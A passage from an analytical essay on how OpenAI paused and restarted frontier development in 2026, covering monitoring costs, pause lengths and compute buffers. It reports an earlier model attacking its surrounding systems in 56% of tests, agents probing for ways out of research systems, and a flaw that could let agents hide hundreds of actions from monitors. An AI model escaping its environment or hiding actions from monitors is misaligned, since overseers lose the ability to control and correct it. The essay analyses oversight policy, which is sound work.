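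OpenAI's new safeguards were substantial. The company extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models used tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are supposed to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. It also used the July break-in as the basis for a test of whether a model facing very hard tasks would attack the surrounding systems instead. An earlier model tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

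Incidents triggered most of these pauses, and none began because a measured buffer had run out. OpenAI raised the alarm about Astra when it could no longer rule out that the model had already crossed the critical level.

OpenAI did have an earlier signal, because in February it had released the first model it treated as "high" in hacking. Its 2023 framework didn't say how long the gap between "high" and "critical" would be. In this case it was about six months, roughly how long a 6x buffer lasts when effective compute grows 35x a year. OpenAI improved its protections against misuse with each release during those months, but it still had to pause in the summer because its research systems weren't secure enough. Six months may have been too short, or the company may have spent the time on the wrong safeguards.

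### How far a company can rely on pausing

The events of 2026 are evidence against the view that no company can stop development. OpenAI voluntarily delayed its largest planned run and accepted what it called great cost and delays to its research. Before 2026, a sceptic could reasonably have predicted that no company in a race would do this. The pauses also gave engineers time to build things, as the 2023 policies had intended.

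Events at OpenAI are some evidence that safeguards can be hurried. On 1 September, less than four weeks after the alarm about Astra, OpenAI said its safeguards were good enough for release. During the September pause, teams of AI agents searched for ways out of the company's research systems and found previously unknown flaws, which engineers then repaired. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, and thinks this will let safeguards improve along with capabilities.

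But the work may have been less complete than it seemed. OpenAI had to stop again about three weeks after it restarted the large run. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several new weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. AI agents may be able to find flaws in days, but independent checking still takes much longer.

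The pauses were also short and partial. OpenAI's August account doesn't mention stopping pretraining, and smaller training runs continued. In the worst case, the imaginary developer notices its warning with six weeks of margin left. If it copied OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses, and all progress stopped during them, the margin would last almost ten weeks, but the developer needs 26. To make the margin last 26 weeks without stopping completely, it would have to hold its progress below a quarter of the normal pace the whole time.

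Nobody has tried a five-month pause. A two-week pause probably reduces a leading company's lead only slightly, but five months could eliminate its lead over a close rival, and Anthropic declined to promise a pause in that situation. The companies also chose when to stop, what to exempt and when they had done enough. US lawmakers were pushing for an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August (Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026), but OpenAI itself decided to restart in August and October.
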